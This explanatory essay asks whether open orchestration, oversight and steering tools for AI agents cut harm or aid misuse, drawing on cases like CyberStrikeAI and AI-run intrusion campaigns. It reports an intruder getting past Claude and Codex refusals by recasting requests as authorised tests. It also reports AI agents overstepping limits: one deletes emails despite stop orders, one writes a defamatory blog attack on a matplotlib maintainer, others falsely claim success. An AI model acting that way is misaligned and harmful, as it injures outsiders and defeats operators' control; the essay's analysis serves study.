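# Do open oversight and steering tools for AI agents also help people misuse them?

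## What orchestration, oversight and steering software does

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. It repeatedly plans, acts and checks the outcome until the work is finished or a person has to step in, whereas a chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one.

Companies now run many agents at once and use software to manage them. Orchestration software splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to agents, passes results between them and restarts failed work. Oversight tools let someone see, record, approve, pause or stop what agents do. Steering tools change what an agent does while it runs. One product often does all of this, and developers often release such products free, with their source code. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agents and sets their goals.

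### A job for twenty agents

Suppose a company wants to check the 2,000 pages of its website for dead links, outdated prices and spelling mistakes. An employee types this goal into the orchestration software and sets the number of agents to twenty.

A lead agent divides the site into a hundred tasks of twenty pages each and puts them on a shared list. Each worker takes a task, finishes it and takes another. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends a shared queue like this for work that splits into independent parts. It also warns that agents working on the same files can make incompatible changes, which is a good reason to divide the site by page.

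The model inside an agent only produces text. To look at a web page, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the address. The orchestration software reads the request, checks whether the agent may make it, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes its next request, and reading twenty pages may take a hundred such cycles.

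One agent finds that every page in the German section shows an old telephone number and writes this in a shared file. The others read it and stop reporting the same fault. Shared memory can also go wrong when agents keep answering each other's notes, which costs money without making progress. Anthropic advises setting a time budget or ending the run once several cycles have produced nothing new.

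When a server fails to respond, the software waits and tries again. Temporal, a company whose software keeps long-running programs running, explains in *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* that its system retries failed model calls, does not repeat calls that have already succeeded, and preserves the agents' work through a restart.

The software keeps a log throughout and prompts the employee for permission when her settings require it. She has let the agents read anything on the site but change nothing without her consent. When one proposes to correct a price on the live site, that agent stops and the software shows her the exact change, while the other nineteen can keep working.

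In the afternoon she sees in the log that several agents are reporting "colour" as a misspelling. She pauses all the agents, tells them that British spelling is correct, and resumes them. The next day she replays one agent's run from a point before the mistake to see whether the new instruction prevents it.

### The layers and who controls them

Four layers make this job possible, and they often belong to different parties.

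| Layer | In the website job | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the pages and writes the next request | The developer, if it hosts the model; the operator, if the operator runs a downloaded copy |
| Orchestration software | Divides the work, runs the loop, asks for approval | The operator, or a vendor that sells the software as a service |
| Tools | Page reader, link tester, website editor | The operator grants access; other companies run many of the services behind the tools |
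| Computing power | Machines that run the model and the orchestration software | A cloud or AI company, or the operator |

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent in a similar way and treats each component as both a source of capability and a possible point of oversight. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) calls the software between the model and the outside world the harness, and argues that it accounts for much of what an agent can do. Liu cites an early result in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of programming problems when developers ran it in a loop that let it revise its work.

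The most consequential difference between operators is whether they use a hosted or an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on the machines of its developer or another company, and the operator sends text to it over the internet. The host can read that text, refuse a request or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numerical parameters that training produces, and run the model without the developer's monitoring. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of hosted models. Control of the other layers varied. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent, while the business software company HubSpot builds on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. An operator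 who runs an open-weight model on private machines controls nearly every layer.

### The oversight functions

Logging means keeping a record of each step, not only of the final answer. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents does this by default. *Integrations and observability* says a typical record includes each model call, each tool call with its output, each handoff from one agent to another, and the automatic checks. Records can still be incomplete. When a run grows too long for the model to take in, the software replaces the older history with a summary, and Liu warns that an auditor may be unable to tell how the summary was produced. Products also differ widely in what they show. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces of actions in 10 of the 30 agents they studied and only summarised reasoning in another 6.

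Alerting software scans the logs while the agents work and notifies someone when an event matches a rule, for example when an agent on the website job requests the customer database. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assessed real-time monitoring and activity logs, along with identifiers that let outsiders see which agent they are dealing with. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* links such monitoring to the detection of misuse and near misses, and lists more than a dozen commercial products for it.

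Permission limits set in advance what an agent can do. In Anthropic's applications, users can mark each action as always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. Other limits restrict which passwords an agent holds and which folders it can open, or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated workspace from which it cannot reach the rest of the machine. The operator sets these limits and can remove them. GitHub's sample programs for its Copilot agent toolkit automatically grant every permission request, presumably to keep the examples short.

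An approval gate stops the agent just before a sensitive action and waits for a decision. LangGraph, LangChain's orchestration framework, saves the exact state of the run at that point and waits indefinitely for a reviewer to accept, reject or edit the action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* allows either a person or a written policy to make the decision. It separates approvals from guardrails, which are automatic checks that can block a step outright. Anthropic observes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts, so its coding tool offers them a whole plan to approve at the start. Requests from twenty agents at once would presumably make the problem worse.

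Pausing keeps the state of a run so that it can continue later, and stopping ends it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop function for 20 of the 30 agents. Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms customers can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Software can also stop a run automatically, and every harness that Liu reviewed caps the number of cycles. Anthropic's experience with its own research system illustrates the need for such limits. Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple queries, according to an Anthropic account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

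Replay restarts a run from a saved point. In LangGraph, the steps before that point keep their results, but LangChain cautions that later steps run again, including model calls and requests to outside services, and may produce different results. Replay is therefore useful for testing a changed instruction, but someone investigating an accident needs the log of the original run.

### Steering by instruction and steering by activations

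Steering by instruction means sending a new message to an agent while it is working. GitHub's toolkit can insert the message into the current turn or hold it until the turn ends. The model receives an inserted message before its next step, but any tool call already under way finishes first. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a similar function for the GPT-6 models that OpenAI hosts, and states that steering does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. For example, telling an agent to leave the prices alone does not restore a price it has already overwritten.

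Steering a fleet of agents is harder than steering one. OpenClaw's *Agent coordination* explains that the open-source assistant program has a command for redirecting a single numbered sub-agent. To use it, the operator must first know which sub-agent has gone wrong. Anthropic says it is still exploring how users can understand and steer work that no longer forms one visible thread.

Activation steering changes a model's internal computations as it processes text. Each layer of the model's neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and the next word depends on them. A steering tool alters these numbers but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

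Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, explain one common method, contrastive activation addition. A researcher collects prompts with two answers each, one that displays a certain behaviour and one that does not. The tool runs both through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and averages the differences over all *n* pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

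Here hᵢ⁺ stands for the activations with the behaviour and hᵢ⁻ for those without it. While the model writes its reply, the tool replaces the activations h at that layer with h + αv. α sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour. Miehling and colleagues built v from examples of flattery and applied it to a small Llama 2 model with α = −10. In their printed example, the unsteered model agreed with the opinion of a user who had introduced herself as a renowned researcher, while the steered model gave a more balanced reply.

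The technique is still delicate. Miehling and colleagues tested a related method that shifts the model's attention towards an instruction, and found that applying it too strongly made the answers worse and the model less likely to follow the instruction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) showed that success depends heavily on which text the researcher takes the activations from, and at what moment. For years, an ordinary written instruction often worked better than steering. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) present the first learned method to consistently beat prompting on AxBench, a large comparison of steering methods, in tests on two small open-weight models.

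Activation steering needs access to the model's internal computation, so in practice the user must have the weights or rely on a host that offers this kind of steering. Logging, alerts, permission limits, approval gates, pausing, replay and steering by instruction work without the weights, because they act on the text and tool calls that pass into and out of the model. A user can run a fleet of agents with free orchestration code and an account with a hosted model.

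### Open release and penetration testing

Open release means publishing source code so that anyone can download, run, change and copy it. Standard licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 grant these rights with few conditions. A fork is an independent copy of a published project that others can maintain after the original is gone. LangGraph carries the MIT licence. In July 2026 the software directory DEV.co reported that LangGraph had about 6,200 forks on the code-hosting site GitHub. That count includes copies nobody has developed further.

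A company can publish an agent's orchestration code while keeping the model closed. Staufer and colleagues count seven agents whose makers publish the surrounding software, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which runs on OpenAI's closed models. But Liu's table lists Codex as closed. Staufer and colleagues are probably right about the software, since OpenAI refers developers to an open-source part of Codex.

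The main open orchestration projects in late 2026 include LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework, which Microsoft declared ready for production in April. The latter's predecessors, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, still appear in many guides, but VentureBeat reports that they now receive only fixes. Oversight functions are mostly built into such frameworks, but there are also separate projects. OODA Loop's *Open-source framework for guardrails around agentic AI* describes one called Superagent, which restricts and logs what agents do. IBM's AI Steerability 360, available under the Apache 2.0 licence, supports activation steering. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster alternative, built on the model-serving program vLLM and meant for both production and research.

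Some orchestration software is used for penetration testing, in which the owner of a computer system authorises testers to break in and report the weaknesses they find. A written scope lists the permitted targets, methods and dates. For agents that do this work, OpenAI recommends checking every sensitive action against the scope before it runs, refusing targets outside it, and blocking the action if the reviewer does not respond. These checks constrain only operators who choose to install them, and an authorised test can involve the same technical steps as a crime.

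Agentic offensive frameworks are orchestration software for penetration testing. Their agents plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion. One such framework, CyberStrikeAI, combines many of the functions above in one product. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) is about intruders who have used another, ARTEX, for their own purposes.

Safety teams and intruders can download the same code. The dispute is over whether releasing such software lowers or raises total harm, compared with not releasing it. Any count of that harm has to include accidents with poorly supervised agents as well as deliberate attacks. The comparison also has to account for what both groups would still have if a developer kept the code private, which includes commercial products, older tools and whatever they could write themselves.

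## Control by the operator and protection of everyone else

The simplest argument for open release is that oversight tools make agents safer, so giving them away makes the world safer. Written out, it rests on four premises:

1. Oversight tools let operators see what their agents do and correct it.
2. Agents under such control do more of what their operators want and less of what they do not want.
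3. Agents that do what their operators want cause less harm to other people.
4. Open release brings the tools to more operators, who then use them.

The first premise more or less describes the software. The second mostly follows from it, although logs have gaps and an instruction can arrive after the damage. The third premise is where the argument fails. An agent that does exactly what its operator wants will keep customers' accounts correct if the operator is a bank, but empty them if the operator is a thief. This difference is easy to miss because "safer" means "under the operator's control" in the first half of the argument and "less dangerous to everyone" in the second. The fourth premise is also weak, since operators can install a free tool and never look at what it records.

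Oversight tools make agents better at following their operator's instructions and stopping on request, but they have no effect on whether the operator intends to respect other people's property, privacy and safety.

Advocates of releasing these tools usually have in mind a well-meaning operator, whose agents cause accidents when they disobey. Better oversight makes those accidents rarer. It also helps a malicious operator with obedient agents cause harm more reliably. The effect is harder to judge when a malicious operator's agents disobey. The attack may fail, but the agents may also destroy files that the operator only meant to copy. Better control could prevent that damage, but this helps the victim little if it also lets the theft succeed.

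The argument can be repaired by making it more modest. Releasing a tool lowers total harm if it prevents more harm from accidents among well-meaning operators than it adds by making attacks easier. That depends on how many well-meaning and malicious operators use the tool, how much it helps them, and how bad the accidents and attacks are.

### CyberStrikeAI's design and purpose

The penetration-testing framework CyberStrikeAI had many oversight functions, but intruders still used it. According to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, a developer using the name Ed1s0nZ first published the code on 8 November 2025. The platform connects an AI model to more than a hundred existing security tools and lets the model choose which to run. Its project page later described it as a platform that "connects planning, execution, human oversight, evidence, and replay in one auditable workspace",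 as quoted in The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The page also told users to test only systems that they owned or had explicit permission to test.

CyberStrikeAI had real oversight functions. According to the documentation for an earlier version, a database stored every conversation and tool call. The operator could pause, resume or stop a long scan, restrict each agent role to certain tools, and cap the number of cycles an agent could run. A dashboard sorted the discovered weaknesses by severity, and the operator could send instructions from a phone through two workplace chat services.

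The same documentation lists built-in safeguards. The software checks that the operator has entered account credentials for the AI model, generates a strong password for the control panel, and requires a login for every request. It also sets time limits and a sandbox for each tool and keeps structured logs. These measures protect the operator's installation and help it run smoothly, but none of them checks whether the owner of a target has agreed to the test. Even the scope check that OpenAI recommends would not establish that, because the operator writes the scope.

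Attackers adopted the platform within months. Team Cymru counted 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026, one of which was also targeting Fortinet network devices. Some of the other twenty may have belonged to legitimate testers, since an address alone is not enough to tell what its user is doing. By November, ThreatBook, the security company that had recently bought the project, had withdrawn the open version, citing attackers' increased use of such tools.

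Team Cymru also assesses that the developer has some ties to the Chinese government, citing contacts with a security company that works for the state and an award from the national vulnerability database. This is weak evidence of what the developer meant the tool for, but the intent matters little here because a tool written in good faith for testers would have given attackers the same functions.

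### What each function does for a bank and for a criminal

Suppose a bank uses agents to answer complaints and correct account records, and a criminal uses agents to break into companies. Both have downloaded the same open-source software.

An approval gate stops the bank's agent before it refunds a fee or changes a credit limit, so that an employee can decide whether the bank's rules allow the change. The criminal can use the same kind of gate to stop an agent before any action that might alert the victim, and then decide whether the action is worth the risk.

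Criminals also have a reason to check their agents' work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses an attack campaign in which the agent regularly claimed access it did not have and treated public information as a significant discovery. People had to check whether the stolen credentials worked. Reviewing an agent's findings before acting on them saves effort for criminals and legitimate operators alike.

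The bank's log lets its safety team find every customer whose record an agent changed, correct the errors and explain them to a regulator, but a criminal can use the same kind of log to keep track of victims. The security company TrendAI examined a server from which an intruder had run CyberStrikeAI with 44 agents. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the platform had probed at least 19 identifiable organisations and produced a report in the same format for each, with an index of evidence. TrendAI concluded that the platform's structured process had generated these reports and that they were not notes the operator had made along the way. After an authorised test, the client uses such a report to repair the weaknesses it lists, whereas the intruder had the list while those weaknesses were still open.

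A stop button lets the bank halt an agent that is writing wrong balances before it reaches the next thousand accounts. It also lets the criminal halt a fleet of agents that has begun to attract attention or run up a large bill. The bank's use of the button limits harm because the bank regards a wrong balance as harm. Stopping the fleet limits the criminal's own losses and reduces the victim's only by chance.

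The bank can use replay to test a corrected instruction. CyberStrikeAI let its operator replay whole attack chains step by step and repeat a step with different settings. A tester needs this to show the system's owner a weakness and later to confirm that a repair has worked. An intruder can use it to find out why an attempt failed. Activation steering gives neither side an advantage, because the same technique can strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

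These oversight functions help the bank protect its customers. It has reason to do so because regulators can fine it, courts can award damages against it, and customers can take their money elsewhere. A criminal who expects to stay anonymous is under much less pressure to protect other people, and the software does not create that pressure.

### Three sources of harm

A fleet of agents can harm outsiders because its operator intends harm, because its operator is careless, or because the agents go beyond an attentive operator's instructions.

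Oversight tools can worsen harm that the operator intends. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) warns that agents, though valuable for everyday work, can make large cyberattacks substantially more viable in the wrong hands. Large attacks are hard to run partly because they are hard to keep track of. One person cannot read everything a hundred agents write, but a dashboard, alerts and uniform reports reduce the reading, so the same person can direct more agents at more targets.

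A careless operator does not intend harm but gives vague instructions, grants broad permissions or fails to check what the agent does. Oversight tools help such an operator only if they are used, so default settings matter a good deal. A framework that requires confirmation by default before it publishes or deletes anything gives outsiders some protection from operators who never change the settings.

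Agents can also exceed their instructions while the operator is watching. Verma (2026), in *Is It Safe to Let Agents Run Amok?*, recounts that an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, even after she insisted that it stop. She had to pull the plug on the machine. An order to stop sent as a message works only if the model complies, whereas a stop function in the surrounding software can end the run whatever the model writes next. Better oversight tools are useful in such a case because the operator already wants to prevent the damage and lacks only the means.

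### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A case from February 2026 could belong to any of the three categories. Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. After a surge of poor contributions written with AI, the project began to require that any new code involve a person who could show they understood the change. An agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change anyway, and Shambaugh closed the request.

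The agent then researched Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. It published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. In his first account, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh calls the post the agent's attempt to bully its way into widely used software by attacking his reputation. The agent later apologised in another post and kept submitting code to other projects.

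The attack persuaded some readers. In a follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. He also explained that the maintainers had reserved the task for newcomers who wanted to learn, and later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

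Verma states flatly that no human directed the agent, but Shambaugh's own account is more careful. He used GitHub data to reconstruct 59 continuous hours of activity, at regular intervals day and night, with the attack appearing eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It does not rule out an instruction from the operator, however, because an agent that otherwise runs by itself can still receive one.

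The operator then came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software, and denied having ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. After weighing this against the other evidence, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while posing as an agent.

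The 75% covers two possible histories of the text file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. This agent's file contained lines such as "Don't stand down" and told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God". The operator may have written a combative file and then left the agent unsupervised, which would be careless. Or the agent may have written some of those lines itself, since OpenClaw lets agents edit the file. In that case it drifted beyond what the operator had asked for, although an operator who doesn't check such edits is careless too. Instructions in plain English were enough to produce the agent's behavior, and Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safeguards.

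Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the threat comes from a few bad actors driving large swarms or from poorly supervised agents that rewrite their own goals, and for the victim he is right. But it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to release an oversight tool, because an approval gate might have stopped a post that the operator did not want, while an operator who had ordered the post would have approved it.

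If the operator's story is true, the case also weakens the assumption that people use the oversight they have. The agent reported comments on its work, and the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had told it to keep a blog so that they could read what it was doing without receiving messages, and the attack appeared on that blog. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept their personal data from leaking but did not protect Shambaugh. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to be more professional, and they left it running for six days after the attack.

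A commenter on Shambaugh's post, who was promoting their own agent program, argued that an approval step would have held the attack in a queue as a draft. That is probably right, and this operator showed so little interest in reading drafts that the post might never have been published. But someone who tells an agent not to ask might well have turned the approvals off.

A full record of the messages between the operator and the agent would settle much of the remaining doubt. Shambaugh has only the agent's public activity on GitHub and what the operator chose to publish, which he notes the operator may have made up. The operator controlled any private record and had the most to lose from it.

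### Features that burden misusers

Supporters of release can reply that some oversight functions hinder misusers, and that records are the best example. TrendAI learned what the CyberStrikeAI intruder had done because the intruder's server was exposed to the internet. Two other operations against Japanese organisations also left their servers exposed. Together, the three operations' servers held target lists, results, logs and command histories. Investigators learned which organisations to look at from the same reports that had helped the CyberStrikeAI intruder manage 19 organisations.

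However, the investigators owed this to the intruders' poor security. A log on a well-protected private machine does not help the public until someone seizes it or hands it over, usually after the harm is done. These records were also incomplete, and The Hacker News reports that nobody yet knew which AI models the attackers had used.

Human checks also slow misusers down. Irregular lists the time attackers spent verifying their agent's claims as one of the practical barriers to fully hands-off attacks, at least for now. But the attackers checked because the agent was unreliable and acting on false claims would have been worse for them than the delay. They will need to check less as models improve. Misusers can more easily avoid an approval prompt that the software imposes, because they can decline to use it.

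Open code weakens both burdens further, because anyone who can edit a program can remove its prompts or stop it from keeping records. Ordinary settings often allow this too. A misuser can therefore keep the dashboard and remove whatever gets in the way. Careless operators are more likely to keep the default settings, so cautious defaults in an open tool should reduce accidents even if they barely constrain attackers.

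Protection against a malicious operator has to come from controls that the operator does not hold. Matplotlib's rule on human contributors kept the agent's code out, although it could not prevent the blog post. The company that hosts a model can also impose controls. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack for someone using their websites. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and no company hosts an open-weight model that runs on a private machine.

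Shambaugh therefore wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners and that hold operators liable. Online platforms would have to enforce these rules. Liability would give careless operators a reason to read the log and leave the approval prompts on. It would do less to deter intruders who already break the law and expect not to be caught.

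## How much a free tool adds to what misusers already have

Some of the harm that intruders do with a free tool would have happened without it. The people who used CyberStrikeAI could have used another framework, an ordinary coding agent or their own code. Marginal uplift is the harm a tool makes possible beyond what the same people could do with what they already have. Supporters of open release often argue that it is close to zero because misusers would switch to an alternative. Several recent intrusions can be used to test this argument because their operators used such alternatives.

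### Choosing a baseline

The idea comes from the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen adds little. Their framework for assessing a risk has six steps:

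1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk or get past the existing defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They also assessed two examples themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, a penetration-testing framework, and there was no known case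 of malicious users succeeding at this with open models. The intrusions described below have made that evidence, from February 2024, outdated, but the method still applies.

The baseline in this framework can be the world as it is or a hypothetical alternative, such as a more restricted release. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted version would be safe. They also acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits or account for what is lost by withholding something useful. A low marginal risk therefore supports release but is not enough to justify it.

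The substitution argument is stronger for code than for model weights. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training the Llama 2 models at about $6 million, so few intruders could replace weights that a developer withheld. Orchestration code is much cheaper to replace, particularly for someone who already has a coding agent to write it.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the comparison with existing tools but argues that one made at release cannot settle how much harm will follow. For example, users may later retrain a model and weaken its protections. The framework proposes explicit triggers for repeating the comparison and notes that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against a baseline.

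Repeated comparisons make sense for orchestration software too, because a year-old estimate of uplift could be too high or too low. A framework published in 2025 becomes more capable when its operator connects a 2026 model, even if its code hasn't changed. The alternatives improve at the same time. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Srsly Risky Biz, argues that freely available models have caught up far enough to be extremely useful for orchestration.

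### The cost of one more target

A simple model shows how much the baseline matters. The cost C of attacking one target is

C = F/N + c + w·t

F is the cost of building or setting up the software, and N is the number of targets that share this cost. Running the AI model on one target costs c. The operator's time costs w per hour, and each target needs t hours of supervision.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an intruder has 200 targets, pays $5 per target for the model and values an hour of work at $50.

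| Software | F | t | F/N | c | w·t | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from scratch | $50,000 | 2 hours | $250 | $5 | $100 | $355 |
| Adapted general coding agent | $2,000 | 0.3 hours | $10 | $5 | $15 | $30 |
| Free specialised framework | $500 | 0.1 hours | $2.50 | $5 | $5 | $12.50 |

The free framework saves $342.50 per target (96%) compared with building from scratch, and $17.50 (58%) compared with using an adapted coding agent. It saves nothing if an equally good free framework already exists. An opponent of release can therefore cite 96% and a supporter can cite zero, and both figures will be correctly calculated.

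The right baseline is what the intruder would have done without the tool, which varies from person to person. Coding agents are now so widely available that few people would write everything by hand, so the second row is probably the most realistic baseline for most intruders.

The saving also depends on the number of targets, N. Compared with the coding agent, the framework saves 1,500/N + 10 dollars per target. An intruder with ten targets saves $160 on each, almost all of it in setup costs, while one with 10,000 saves about $10 on each, almost all of it in supervision. Large-scale attackers would therefore benefit mainly from the oversight functions. Sixty hours of supervision cover 200 targets with the coding agent and 600 with the framework.

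Cost per target does not measure how many attacks succeed. If each target costs C and the intruder breaks into a share p of them, each break-in costs C/p on average. Suppose the framework succeeds against 1% of targets and the coding agent against 3%. Each break-in then costs $1,250 with the framework and $1,000 with the coding agent, although the framework is much cheaper per target.

Good orchestration might instead raise the success rate. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 45 agents their own machines, a shared forum and the goal of finding flaws in 15 open-source projects. The coordinating agents found many flaws that agents working independently had missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little. Coordination let the agents specialise, share tools and check each other's findings.

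But coordination can also spread mistakes. In the campaign described in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, an AI claimed without evidence that an attack had worked, and the claim carried over into later tasks. Other agents kept receiving assignments based on that claim, although more than 27 follow-up tests failed. Errors like this increase both model costs and supervision time.

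### What defenders pay

Defenders can run the same software on their own systems, but they also have to repair what it finds. Their cost per system is

C = F/N + c + w·t + r·v

where v is the number of flaws found in each system and r is the cost of repairing one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 200 systems has two serious flaws and each repair costs $400. Testing and repairing a system costs $830 with the adapted coding agent and $812.50 with the free framework. The framework saves the defender 2%, compared with 58% for the intruder. A company with only 20 systems saves about 9%, because it has fewer systems to share the setup cost.

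These percentages describe costs, and a repair that prevents a break-in can be worth far more than $400. But they show that cheaper searching may not reduce the defender's main expense. A company that cannot afford more repairs gains little from a longer list of flaws. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, found in its 2025 report that 31% of serious vulnerabilities were still unaddressed, according to TechDay Asia. Kapoor and colleagues point to another disadvantage for defenders, who must deal with every flaw while an attacker needs only one that works.

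AI may also make software easier to repair. The security company Alias Robotics reports a 2025 study of attack-and-defence contests in which defensive agents patched successfully in 54.3% of cases, while offensive agents gained initial access in 28.3%. This is encouraging, but patching and gaining access are different tasks, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the defenders' advantage. A company must also test a repair against its other software and sometimes interrupt a service to install it. How much defenders gain in practice depends on how quickly they adopt the tools.

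### Intruders with self-built software or an ordinary coding agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that was using its own model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. Over ten days Anthropic mapped the extent of the operation and banned the accounts it identified. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and the investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. They estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

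GTG-1002 wrote its own orchestration software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software connected the agents to standard open-source testing tools such as network scanners and password crackers. It also had approval gates, where people decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. A well-funded group can evidently build such oversight functions itself, so withholding a free framework would probably not have stopped GTG-1002.

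The investigation also gives a rough real-world value for t. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, while the person spent five to twenty minutes. The two stages together took 0.12 to 0.5 hours of human time, a range that includes the invented 0.3 hours for an adapted coding agent. These are only two examples, and they do not show how long people spent checking the agents' false claims across all 30 targets. Anthropic also did not estimate what the software had cost to build.

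Outsiders had little way to check this account. Check Point Research (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. If the group used other models, those models' share of the work is unknown.

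A very different intruder worked without any orchestration software of his own. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that a friend of the research group found him using their server to attack others, and copied his working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, including the prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

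Claude Code did most of the work, running from a copy the intruder had stolen from a software developer. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he often gave instructions as vague as "recon this" and let the agent research exposed services, write the attack code and collect the data. For each company breached, the agent also drafted a report estimating what the data might be worth. Across all the sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. The intruder usually got past them by rewording his request as part of an authorised test.

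This is good evidence for the substitution argument. A general coding agent did the planning, the technical work and the reports, and its setup probably cost the intruder far less than the $2,000 in the model. OALABS adds that the AI models were at least one generation old and that less restrictive ones such as Kimi could probably do the same. But the published accounts do not give the number of companies he failed to break into, so nobody can calculate his success rate from them. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

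Other intruders use similar tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on a study by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, of AI records that hackers had accidentally left exposed. The study found that hackers of all skill levels were developing attacks, mostly with the help of closed models. But Talos says it collected the prompt logs that applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the machines that run them, which makes the prevalence of closed models less surprising. This collection would miss an intruder who used an open-weight model privately and kept no logs.

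### Intruders with general-purpose open agents

Some intruders start from free agent software not designed for penetration testing. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a lone operator who ran a DeepSeek model inside Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program from Nous Research. The operation came to light because the agent, in response to one of the operator's commands, started a file server in his home directory, which exposed his scripts, target lists, command history and session logs to the internet.

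Unit 42 reconstructed one session from 7 May 2026 and could recover no instruction from the operator after the initial task. The agent found 84 installations of one program and attacked one that was vulnerable, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten product families and chose a popular workflow program with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. Its attacks on these also failed, because the forms it needed required a login.

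None of the autonomous attacks fully compromised its target. The operator's manual attacks, which used conventional scripts, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. He tried to exploit more than 460 targets across the two methods. In the cost model, the agent brought t close to zero, but p was also zero, so it produced no break-ins.

This distinction is easy to miss. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* opens by linking the AI-driven attacks to data theft, and only later explains that the autonomous attacks failed and the manual ones succeeded.

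Unit 42 thinks the attacks narrowly failed, since targets with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable to them. It also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. The victim count may be too low, because the operator had deleted a list of further targets before the researchers arrived. These points suggest that another run could have gone differently, but they are not evidence that autonomous operation had already increased the harm the operator did.

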